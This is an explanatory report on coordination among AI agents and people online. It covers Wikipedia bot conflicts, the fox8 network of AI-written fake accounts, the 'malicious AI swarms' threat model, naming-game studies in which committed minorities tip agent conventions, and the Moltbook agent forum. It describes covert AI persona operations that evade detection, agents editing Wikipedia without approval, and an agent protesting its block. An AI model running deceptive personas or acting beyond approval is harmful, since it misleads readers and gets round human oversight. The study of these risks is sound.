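# How AI agents and people work together online to monitor and to influence: coordination, emergent behaviour and failure

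## What a collective of AI agents and people is, and what it does online

An AI agent is a language model that uses software to take actions, such as searching, posting or sending messages, over many steps toward a goal. A collective is several agents, with or without people, whose actions affect one another in the same online setting. Some collectives monitor online content to find, check, label or report something in it. Others serve influence operations, which are organised attempts to shift opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind them. Monitoring and influence require many of the same capabilities. For example, a system that looks for rumours about a flood so that a fact-checker can answer them needs to search, read and draft text, as does a system that looks for those rumours to spread them.

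### Inside an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text, and keeps nothing from one session to the next. It becomes an agent when it is run by a surrounding program, which gives it a goal, a list of tools and some recent history. The model replies with a request, such as to search a forum for a phrase. The program runs the search and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the job is finished or the program stops it.

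An agent can do only what its tools allow. For example, an agent with read access to a forum can monitor it but needs the password to an account to post. An agent's memory is usually a file or database where the program stores notes. The program copies relevant notes into later prompts, so the agent can continue a conversation from Monday on Friday.

An agent that posts may also have a persona, an invented identity with a history and style that it maintains on an account. The persona can consist of a paragraph of instructions (age, town, opinions, spelling habits) and the account's earlier posts. It need not deceive anyone, since a help-desk agent with a name and a cheerful tone also has one, but it becomes a problem when readers mistake it for a person. One program can run hundreds of personas on copies of a single model, so the number of accounts in a collective is a poor guide to the number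 of separate judgements in it.

### Three ways to arrange several agents

Suppose an election office wants to catch false claims about where people can vote. It could build a pipeline of agents that always work in the same order: one collects posts, the next compares them with the official list of polling places, and the last drafts a correction. A pipeline is easy to inspect because every stage leaves an output, but it also carries early mistakes into later stages. If the collecting agent misses posts in Spanish, no later agent will see them.

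The office could instead use an orchestrator, an agent or program that assigns tasks to other agents and combines their results. The orchestrator might send one agent to each district and move agents when most of the rumours turn out to come from one place. This makes the group more flexible but also gives it a weak point, because anyone who misleads or disables the orchestrator does the same to every agent under it.

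In a group of peers, nobody assigns the work. Each agent sees what the others produce, on a shared page or in the public feed, and acts on it. Such a group can carry on when one member drops out. Because each agent's output becomes another's input, this is also probably the arrangement most likely to produce emergent behaviour, a pattern in the group that no single agent's instructions specified. For example, one agent guesses that a post is false, a second treats the guess as evidence, and soon the whole group holds a firm view with little evidence. Real systems often mix these arrangements. An orchestrator might set the theme each morning, for instance, and peers improvise for the rest of the day.

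### Where people sit

People can set a collective's goal, approve its actions, rate its output, or be its audience. Wikipedia's handling of vandalism is an example of people in the approving role. ClueBot NG, a program that detects vandalism, undoes a bad edit and, in egregious cases, reports it on a page for administrators. A human administrator decides what to do about the account, and a helper bot then removes the report from the queue. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, describe this as an established workflow between humans and bots. ClueBot NG is a classifier, not a language-model agent, but people and language-model agents can divide the work in the same way, with software doing the monitoring and clerical work and a person making the decision that could lead somebody to lose their account.

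An early case of influence is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that the computer scientists Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described in 2023. They found it by searching for a stock phrase from ChatGPT's refusals, in which it identified itself as an AI language model. Accounts in the network had posted the phrase as if it were an ordinary tweet. The accounts had invented profiles and stolen images, replied to and reposted one another, and promoted suspect websites, many of them about cryptocurrency. An unidentified operator set the network's goal, and Twitter users saw the posts without knowing what had written them. It seems that nobody read the posts before they went out, since anyone who had would have removed the refusals.

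### How coordination fails

Four problems recur when several agents share a setting.

- **Duplicated work:** several agents do the same job because none of them knows that another has it in hand.
- **Conflicting actions:** one agent undoes what another has done.
- **Agreement on a wrong answer:** the agents copy one another's mistake, or they make the same mistake separately because they share a model or a source (correlated error).
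- **Inability to tell members from outsiders:** an agent cannot be sure whether a message comes from a colleague, a stranger or an adversary, and people on the site cannot be sure which accounts are agents.

The best-known early evidence on conflicting actions comes from a study of Wikipedia, and a later study showed how easily researchers can misread that evidence. Both studies concern bots in the older sense, scripts that follow fixed rules and edit from their own accounts. Their data end before anyone ran language-model agents on the site.

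Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia during roughly its first ten years. They treated a revert, an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, as a sign of disagreement. On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the decade, compared with 3 times for humans reverting other humans. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues thought this probably happened because volunteers each build and run their own bots with no formal way to coordinate with other owners.

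Bots edit far more than people do, so the contrast between 105 and 3 is less serious than it sounds. In the same researchers' supporting figures, reverts between bots made up 0.2 per cent of edits on English Wikipedia, and reverts between humans made up 7.9 per cent.

Geiger and Halfaker also made a deeper objection, that a revert between bots is usually not a disagreement. Their main example concerns redirects, the pages that forward a reader from an alternative title to the article. Suppose page A redirects to article B. An editor renames B as C, so A now leads to B and B leads to C. A bot finds this double redirect and points A straight at C. Months later another editor changes the title back to B, and a different bot points A at B again. Page A is now as it was before the first bot's edit, so this counts as one bot reverting the other. In 2009 this happened to a page about relations between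 Japan and the United States, when two bots running the same code, Xqbot and DarknessBot, updated the redirect after human editors changed their minds about the spacing around a dash.

To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker used more than 60 text patterns to sort the reverts in seven language editions by the short summaries that bots leave with their edits. Repairs to double redirects and to links between language editions made up 95.8 per cent of bot-on-bot reverts in articles. By their most cautious estimate, no more than 4 per cent were real conflict. The estimate fell to about 0.5 per cent when they kept only pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on a page, and within 180 days.

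Their method has a weakness, because an edit summary records what a developer meant the bot to do, which may differ from what it did. One faulty bot deleted references in edits labelled as rescuing them. Geiger and Halfaker therefore checked random samples of the actual changes. Both were also veteran Wikipedians, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site. This background helped them interpret the edit records, but arguably also gave them a stake in the answer. Even so, the redirect example alone shows that counting reverts is not a reliable way to count fights. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves traced most of the reverts to bots that maintain links between languages, and they believed the pattern had ended after 2013, when a shared database called Wikidata took over those links. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*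 (2024) still follows the older reading, attributing reverts between bots mainly to differing guidelines and instructions. The evidence better supports Geiger and Halfaker's view.

They did find some real fights, and the causes are worth separating.

| Bots | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012 over how to write a link | The developers had given them opposing rules without noticing |
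| AnomieBOT and CyberBot II | 396 reverts in July 2016, 41 of them on one page in four days | A bug made CyberBot II delete references that AnomieBOT then restored |
| RussBot and Cydebot | A short revert war over the name of a category | An administrator updated the instructions for one bot and forgot the other |

The owners in these three cases did not disagree about what the encyclopedia should contain. A person had to notice the loop and fix it, which took days in one case and more than two years in another.

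The other coordination problems also appear in this material. Duplicated work is harmless when bots fix redirects, because several bots look for them at once and any that arrives late finds nothing left to do. But many of these bots share one piece of code, so a fault in it would affect them all at once. Telling members from outsiders took work even though Wikipedia asks owners to give each bot a separate, clearly named account. Tsvetkova and colleagues began with 6,627 suspected bots, mostly identified by name, and could confirm 1,549. Most of the accounts they had to check by hand belonged to vandals or ordinary people.

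### Wikipedia's rules in 2026

Wikipedia's rules for scripts still apply, and editors now enforce them against AI agents too. The site's bot policy requires approval, a separate account and responsible operation, and it also covers scripts that only assist a human editor. In March 2026 editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an AI agent that had been writing articles without approval, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. Blog posts in the agent's name then complained about the block. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes one that objects to being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its topics. Gizmodo reported that the man who ran the agent later conceded he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. An outsider could not have told from the posts how much of the protest came from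 the agent and how much from its owner.

English Wikipedia adopted a stricter guideline on text the same month, after a discussion among more than 40 editors. Editors now may not put content from language models into new or existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The previous rule covered only articles generated from scratch. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own prose, and may adopt some of them after human review if the model adds no content of its own. People fluent in both languages may still use models to translate, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The guideline sets no specific penalty, but repeated misuse can count as disruptive editing and lead to a ban.

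Wikipedia's cofounder Jimmy Wales told the news agency AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly, because "you can't really trust it enough". He said agents could still help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (*Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*).

Such rules bind only the operators who apply for approval. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated (Holt, 2026, *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity*). The edits were not on pages that general readers see, and the foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*). The foundation had to run its own investigation to learn about the edits.

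### Malicious AI swarms

An approved bot on Wikipedia carries a label. A covert collective depends on having none, and the most cited description of what one might become is a policy paper that 22 researchers published in *Science* in January 2026. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

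1. The agents keep persistent identities and memory, so an account can build up a past.
2. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content, so that no two accounts sound alike.
3. They adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to how people respond.
4. They operate with minimal human oversight.
5. They can work across several platforms.

Investigators generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, such as accounts that use identical wording or post in the same minute. A swarm that varied its slang and posting hours would remove much of that signal. Schroeder and colleagues worry most directly about synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree, created by accounts under common direction. People reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence, so a reader who mistakes one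 operator's hundred accounts for a hundred independent people will change their view too much.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, warns of possible harms and proposes responses, from swarm detectors to an international observatory, but reports no new experiment. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims" that may materialise. They also made their wording more careful before publication, changing the 2025 preprint's statement that a single adversary "can operate" thousands of AI personas to "could operate" in *Science*.

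The argument is weakest on how much a swarm would change people's minds. Schroeder and colleagues start from the Russian Internet Research Agency, whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts by hand around the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of that material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign that human labour was limited by its cost, pace and ability to learn from failure, and that AI could lift those limits. They may be right, but the figures are at least as compatible with a shortage of receptive readers, which cheaper text would not fix. In the preprint, they also note that field experiments find modest attitude shifts, if any. The definition is still useful as a checklist for examining real cases.

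Compared with it, fox8 looks like an earlier stage. The network was more advanced than the older botnets, which the preprint compares to megaphones repeating one script, because it had personas, a common purpose and machine-written text that differed from post to post. But it worked on a single platform, and Yang and Menczer did not observe it adapting to its audience. Its coordination still exposed it, because the accounts formed a dense cluster and interacted mostly with one another, while the software then available for recognising AI-written text could not distinguish them from human accounts. The case is also clearly biased, because Yang and Menczer could find fox8 thanks to its operator's carelessness. Their search would have missed a network whose operator filtered out the refusals.

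### How far an operation spreads

None of the five properties concerns success. For that, investigators often turn to the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an analyst of influence operations, published in 2020. It has six categories and rates an operation by how far its content travelled beyond its own accounts:

1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms but stays within one community on each.
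3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media outside those platforms pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

A thousand fake accounts that talk only to one another on one site belong in the lowest category, however much they post. A single forged document that a minister repeats in a speech belongs near the top. The scale measures spread, not persuasion, so an operation can rise on it without changing any votes. It also works only if investigators can tell the operation's accounts from those of organic users, who have no part in it. Convincing personas make that harder. If a swarm's agents pose as members of five different communities, a story that only those agents have shared can look as if it has already spread beyond them.

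## The naming game: how agents settle on a shared convention

The accounts in a covert operation agree because an operator wants them to, but a group can also reach agreement without anyone directing it, as people did with the handshake. The handshake is a convention, an arbitrary practice that everyone in a group shares although another would have worked as well. A convention that forms without direction is a kind of emergent behaviour.

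In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested whether groups of language models form conventions in this way. They used the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name without consulting each other. Researchers had already run the game with simple programs and with people, so the models could be compared with both.

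### How the game works

The standard group had 24 agents and ten possible names, all single letters. Each turn went as follows:

1. The program drew two agents at random.
2. It gave each agent the rules and the list of names, reshuffled every time so that no name could win by coming first.
3. It also showed each agent a memory of its own last five turns, with its picks, its partners' picks and its points. The memory was empty at the start.
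4. Both agents picked a name at the same moment. If the names matched, each gained 100 points. If not, each lost 50.
5. The program added the result to both memories and drew another pair.

No agent saw the whole group or learned that there was one. The prompt, printed in full in the paper's preprint (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), described 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2". An agent therefore had a reason to match its partner but none to seek agreement across the group. It also could not reason in writing, because the prompt asked for the name first and the program cut replies off after six tokens (short fragments of text).

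The experiment covered four models: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from Meta, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet from Anthropic. Every group consisted of copies of a single model.

### Six pairings with four agents

Ashery and colleagues recorded how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct responded to short histories when the list had only two names, Q and M. After its first turn, an agent repeated its name 99.4 per cent of the time if it had matched its partner, and switched 97.3 per cent of the time if it had not. The table below shows an imaginary group of four agents. Their pairings and picks are invented, but the percentages are those measured in the study.

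| Pairing | Agents | Picks | Points each | Most likely next picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q, M | −50 | Agent 1: M (95%). Agent 2: Q (99.5%) |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | Q, M | −50 | Agent 3: M (95%). Agent 4: Q (99.5%) |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | M, Q | −50 | Agent 1: M (55%). Agent 4: M (85%) |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | M, Q | −50 | Agent 3: M (55%). Agent 2: M (85%) |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | M, M | +100 | M for both |
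| 6 | 3 and 4 | M, M | +100 | M for both |

The first four pairings all fail. By then the agents have picked each name four times, but every agent is now more likely to pick M than Q. In pairing 5, the two agents have a 47 per cent chance of matching on M (0.549 × 0.848) and a 7 per cent chance of matching on Q. Once two agents match on M, each is likely to offer it to its next partner, and the name spreads.

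This works only if agents remember more than one turn. If they switched after every miss, two mismatched agents would trade names, and the number of agents using each name would stay the same. An agent that remembers two misses does not always switch again, which lets the group escape this loop.

### What the groups settled on

Groups of agents choosing from ten names settled on a single one with each of the four models. Three of the models did so by population round 15, while Llama-2-70b-Chat, the least advanced, took longer. If a round means as many pairings as there are agents, as in the team's later work, 15 rounds is about 360 pairings, or 30 turns per agent. Groups of Llama-3-70B-Instruct also converged when they had 200 members and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

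Some names won far more often than others, though each should have won about equally often if the names were interchangeable. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a preference in the group's choices that its members do not show when tested alone. The game with two names gives the clearest evidence. The table uses raw counts from the preprint's supplement to show the results of that game alongside a test of how many agents it takes to overturn a settled name.

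| Model | First picks that were M | Runs that settled on M | Committed agents needed to replace Q | Committed agents needed to replace M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama-2-70b-Chat | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

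Agents running Llama-3-70B-Instruct picked M slightly less often than Q when their memory was empty, but M still became the shared convention in every run. The evidence for Claude-3.5-Sonnet is much weaker, because the split was 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time.

For the last two columns, Ashery and colleagues started each group in full agreement on one name. They then introduced a committed minority, agents that always gave the other name whatever their partners did. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that converts the rest. In an earlier experiment with people, it was about 25 per cent. For the models it ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, a majority, and groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct switched from Q to M without any committed agents.

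The 2 per cent figure is the most alarming but has the weakest evidence. It represents one agent in a group of 48, observed in three runs, and the agents in those runs remembered only three turns, while those in the other runs remembered five. The shorter memory probably made them easier to convert.

### How unbiased agents make a biased group

In the four-agent example, Agent 1 picked Q and then M, missed both times, and would next pick M 55 per cent of the time. Agent 2 picked M and then Q, also missed both times, and would next pick Q only 15 per cent of the time. These figures would be equal if the model treated the two letters alike. The difference cannot appear on an agent's first turn, when it has no history to respond to, but over many pairings it tips the group towards M.

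The agents were therefore "unbiased" only in the sense that they had no measurable preference when their memory was empty. Each one did have a preference after certain histories, and playing in a group produced those histories. Fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, does not seem to cause these preferences. The preprint's supplement describes a version of Llama-3.1-70B without fine-tuning that was nearly neutral between two random strings on the first turn but picked one of them 63 per cent of the time on the second.

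A follow-up by Flint (named as Ashery on the first paper), Aiello and colleagues (2025), *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, supports this account. They measured how a single copy of a model responds to every possible memory, then used those responses to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of live models. Researchers can therefore predict a group's bias from one model if they test it on all the histories a group can generate and work out how often each will occur.

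Flint and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Phi-4, on eleven pairs of words with more social meaning than Q and M. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' initial preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created one where there was none. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two, although single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

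Group size also affected which word won. Small groups could settle on either word because early chance could decide the result. In larger groups chance averaged out, and above some size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests a dozen agents may therefore see what looks like an even mix of outcomes and miss the one that thousands of agents would reliably reach.

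### Critical mass in later studies

Later work confirms that committed agents can overturn a convention, but the share needed varies widely. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated the critical mass for many pairs of names in large groups of agents, using four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In groups using a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could move everyone from one name to another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For a different pair, the change happened spontaneously in one direction, but no committed group of any size could bring about the reverse. In some Llama groups, even the smallest committed minority broke the existing agreement, but no minority could get the group to agree on the new name.

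Flint and colleagues also found that an attacker can sometimes change a convention with fewer committed agents by going through a third name. For example, a committed group might first move everyone from A to C, which is easy, and then from C to B, when moving them directly from A to B would have taken a majority. However, fewer than 10 per cent of routes through one intermediate name needed a smaller total of committed agents than the direct route.

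*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) measured the critical mass, or the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention, in several models and compared it with the human figure of 25 per cent. Two models needed 20 per cent and five needed 30 per cent or more. In two others, no tested share overturned the convention, and two more never formed one. The ability to form conventions is therefore common but not universal among models, and one model's critical mass is a poor guide to another's.

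The same study found that a group can look coordinated only because its agents share a default. For five models, all of the first twenty pairings matched, always on the first name in the list, so the agents had no need to learn from one another. Ashery and colleagues had avoided this problem by shuffling the list for every agent at every turn.

### Did the agents recognise the game?

Language models were probably trained on much of the long scientific literature about the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may have been reproducing what they had learned about such games. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave repeating the matched name as the best move after a match. Fewer predicted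 that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the experiment's code leaves an agent only the matched name to choose after each success, which would make repeating it trivial.

In a *Reply* to that paper, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the game and works only within a pair. Different pairs match on different names at first, so the group could not agree if agents stuck to their first success. Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player, so the group's behaviour is unlikely to come from the models recalling research on populations.

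The reply is convincing on collective bias, because the literature on coordination games gives no reason to prefer M over Q. The groups of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also abandoned Q, which an agent following the textbook advice to repeat a successful name would not have done. The reply is less convincing on convergence, because the agents' basic habit of repeating a name after a match and switching after a miss is close to textbook advice, and they may well have learned it from a textbook. A learned habit is as relevant as an invented one for predicting agents at work online, since they have the same kind of training. It would be a serious flaw if the groups were meant as stand-ins for human societies, but Ashery and colleagues explicitly do not use them that way.

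### Taking away the reward and mixing the models

Two further objections are that real discussions don't award points for agreement, and that 24 copies of one model barely resemble a society. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, changed both conditions. Their prompt mentions no reward or goal of agreement, only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing. One agent gives a label, and the other adds it to a memory of the last 20 labels it has received.

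Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials in each of seven model families. Each group had eight agents from each of three models in one family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. At the start, each agent's memory contained only its own model's label, a meaningless five-letter string. In every family, the stronger the model, the more often its label won. With only two models and two labels, the larger model's label won between 67 and 83 per cent of trials in the four families tested.

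Their explanation is that larger models stick more consistently to whatever label is most common in their memory. Agents of a smaller model respond more loosely, so they drift towards the label that the larger model's agents keep repeating. Minegishi and colleagues express this as a weight *w* for each model. If *x* is a label's current share of what the agents say, the label gains ground when *w* times *x* is above the group's average:

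growth rate of label *k* = *w*ₖ*x*ₖ − (*w*₁*x*₁² + *w*₂*x*₂² + *w*₃*x*₃²)

The estimated weights for three models in Google's Gemma 4 family were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from largest model to smallest. When each label has a third of the group, the products are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and their average is 1.02. The largest model's label therefore grows fastest and the smallest model's shrinks. Because the product includes the label's share, *x*, a label that gains a lead also grows faster. In the trials, the largest Gemma model's label won 78 per cent of the time.

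Minegishi and colleagues estimated these weights from the same trials they are meant to explain, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful advance prediction would be. The effect may also depend on large gaps in ability. When they mixed three models of nearly equal size from different families, the labels won 39, 36 and 25 per cent of trials, which is close to chance.

Results from other studies of mixed groups differ. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups of agents coined new Korean words. Groups that combined four different models settled on a shared name in 97 per cent of sessions, compared with 79 to 100 per cent for single-model groups. However, a session counted as a success if as few as two agents reported the same name at the end. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) found that an agent may see another model family's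 convention without adopting it.

So agreement in the naming game does not depend on points or on every agent being the same. But the agents exchange only single labels, and no label can be right or wrong. The game is much more like a group settling on a hashtag or a date format than an argument over whether a polling station has closed, where somebody can check the answer.

### Groups with people in them

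In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people developed shared descriptions over repeated rounds, and so did pairs of models, but pairs of one person and one model consistently failed to. In a second experiment, a new prompt made messages in mixed pairs about as long as those in human pairs, but the mixed pairs still shared fewer words and understood each other less accurately. Distrust of machines is unlikely to be the reason, because participants could not reliably tell when their partner was an AI system.

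*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) varied the share of AI agents in larger groups of people and agents who described things to one another, and the groups did not change steadily as that share rose. A critical mass measured among agents is therefore a poor guide to how many automated accounts it would take to change people's habits on a forum.

Agents in the naming game settle on a single convention partly because the game lets any agent meet any other. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined agents that wrote on many shared pages and tended to copy the wording already on the page. Conventions became consistent within each page but differed between pages.

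## Moltbook: a forum where agents post to agents

Moltbook is a public forum, modelled on Reddit, that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026 for agents belonging to thousands of separate owners. Agents start threads in communities called submolts, comment and vote, while people may only watch. Unlike in the naming game, no researchers decide which agents meet or limit what they can reply.

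In Moltbook's first week, posts about a new religion, plots against humanity and a private language for agents made news around the world. Researchers have since collected millions of posts and comments, which show much less interaction between agents, and more involvement by people, than those posts suggested.

### How an agent joins and posts

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. An owner installs it on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Claude and sends it requests through a messaging app. The owner can also give it access to email, calendars and other accounts. Skills, which are folders of written instructions, let it do new tasks.

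Moltbook is one of these skills. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe how it works:

1. The agent registers an account with a single request to Moltbook's server.
2. The owner claims the account by email and with a post on X.
3. The agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, a scheduler that wakes it at set times with a list of jobs.
4. At each check-in, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. It reads the feed, and may comment or write a post.

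At launch, agents checked in every few hours, and on 5 February Moltbook shortened the interval to 30 minutes. Owners can also set their agents' routines. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran agents that woke every 20 minutes and followed seven steps, starting with replies to comments on their own posts. An owner can write a personality file that sets the agent's tone and interests, or order a particular post at any time. Owners do not have to read a post before it goes out.

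### Who can post

The owner's post on X linked an account to a person but did not show that an agent had written the account's posts. Anyone with the account's key, the secret code that authorises its requests, could send a post straight to the server. Reece Rogers, a journalist writing for *Wired*, got onto the forum by copying the commands that agents use.

In the first days, an outsider could also post from somebody else's account. 404 Media reported on 31 January that Moltbook had left its database unsecured, which let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The security firm Wiz found that the exposed data included about 1.5 million keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Moltbook went offline and reset every key. Schlicht had said that an AI assistant built the site for him and that he wrote none of the code.

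The exposed data also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them to only one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion does not follow, because one person can hold many X accounts, and 71 per cent of these had a default picture and no bio.

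In February Moltbook added a test to keep people out. Before a post appears, its author must solve a maths puzzle written in garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. People can get past it by having a model solve the puzzle for them. Even a perfect test would show only that a model had handled the post, because an agent can solve the puzzle and then publish its owner's words.

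Zerhoudi and colleagues date the puzzle test to 25 February. In the following week, the share of posts marked as verified fell from 60 to 28 per cent, while the share flagged as spam rose from 8 to 16 per cent. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time, so the test may not have caused the extra spam.

### Many comments, few conversations

The main studies of the forum cover different periods. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) described its first days, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to separate human from agent activity in the first two weeks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of Moltbook with six months of Reddit in 2008, when Reddit's users had just become able to create communities. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues,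 2026) also drew on conversations with owners.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | 13,875 | 115,031 | Reply network, repeated text |
| Li | 27 January to 10 February | 226,938 | 447,043 | Timing of posts, reply network |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 1.3 million | 6.7 million | Replies, votes, topics, archived instruction files |
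| Lai and colleagues | 27 January to 15 June | 3.0 million | 10.4 million | Similarity of texts over time, 11 interviews, survey of 53 owners |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January to 31 July | 3.3 million | 17.7 million | Similarity of texts, reply network |

Agents seldom reply to comments. In Holtz's data, 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 per cent of threads with comments, every comment replied directly to the original post, and that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads. The checklist probably explains part of this, because until about 1 March it had no step for checking replies to an agent's own posts.

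Agents also rarely return a comment, though estimates vary. The share of exchanges that went both ways was 19.7 per cent in Holtz's data, 1.1 per cent in Li's and 3.3 per cent in Zerhoudi and colleagues'. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their figure with 22 per cent on Twitter, but that counts mutual follows, and following takes less effort than commenting. Di Ciocco and colleagues make a fairer comparison by applying the same measure to Moltbook and Reddit. The pattern of one account commenting on two others that never respond was much more common on Moltbook, and nearly every pattern that included a reply was rarer.

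Much of the text is repetitive. Holtz found that 34.1 per cent of messages in the first days were exact copies of viral templates. By 9 March one community, m/general, held 63.4 per cent of all posts. Nearly two-thirds of those, or about two-fifths of all posts on the forum, were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

A few accounts and posts dominate the activity. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10 per cent of posts received 96.64 per cent of upvotes. Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments collected up to 5 February, almost all of them on 5 February itself. When two of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests that a single script ran them. Their share of all comments may have been much smaller, because Li's full collection held only 11.6 per cent of the comments posted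 in the two weeks it covered.

### Where shared habits come from

Some of the habits that agents on Moltbook share come from the files the platform gives them, though others could be conventions like those in the naming game. The phrase "my human", for an agent's owner, appeared in 9.4 per cent of the messages Holtz studied. Li found the phrase in the skill file that Moltbook gives every agent, which also included a suggestion to share something the agent had done for its human that day. The crowding in m/general has a similar explanation, since every posting example in the files used that community.

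Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how much these files affect agents' behaviour by comparing 41 archived copies and measuring behaviour before and after six changes. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist and added an instruction not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48 per cent. An earlier change, on 8 February, limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average first-day activity fell from 33 actions to 4. That drop is harder to interpret because the week before the change included the comment flood of 5 February, and new agents still averaged 3.57 posts a day, more than the rule allowed.

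Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore general advice until it becomes a step in the checklist, but their evidence on upvoting is weak. After Moltbook made upvoting an explicit step, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. Even so, a single file did change how much thousands of separately owned agents posted, so Moltbook is partly run by an orchestrator, although it looks like a group of peers.

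There is little evidence that agents enforce norms on one another. Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6 per cent of upvotes. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The evidence that agents influence one another is also thin. According to an automated classifier, 64.6 per cent of comments had no argumentative link to the posts they answered. Lai and colleagues found that agents' posts grew slightly more alike over the weeks, but shared models and instructions could produce this without any copying. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), based on data up to 6 May, attributes differences in language between communities to the agents each one attracts rather than to agents adapting to one another.

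### Religions, plots and private languages

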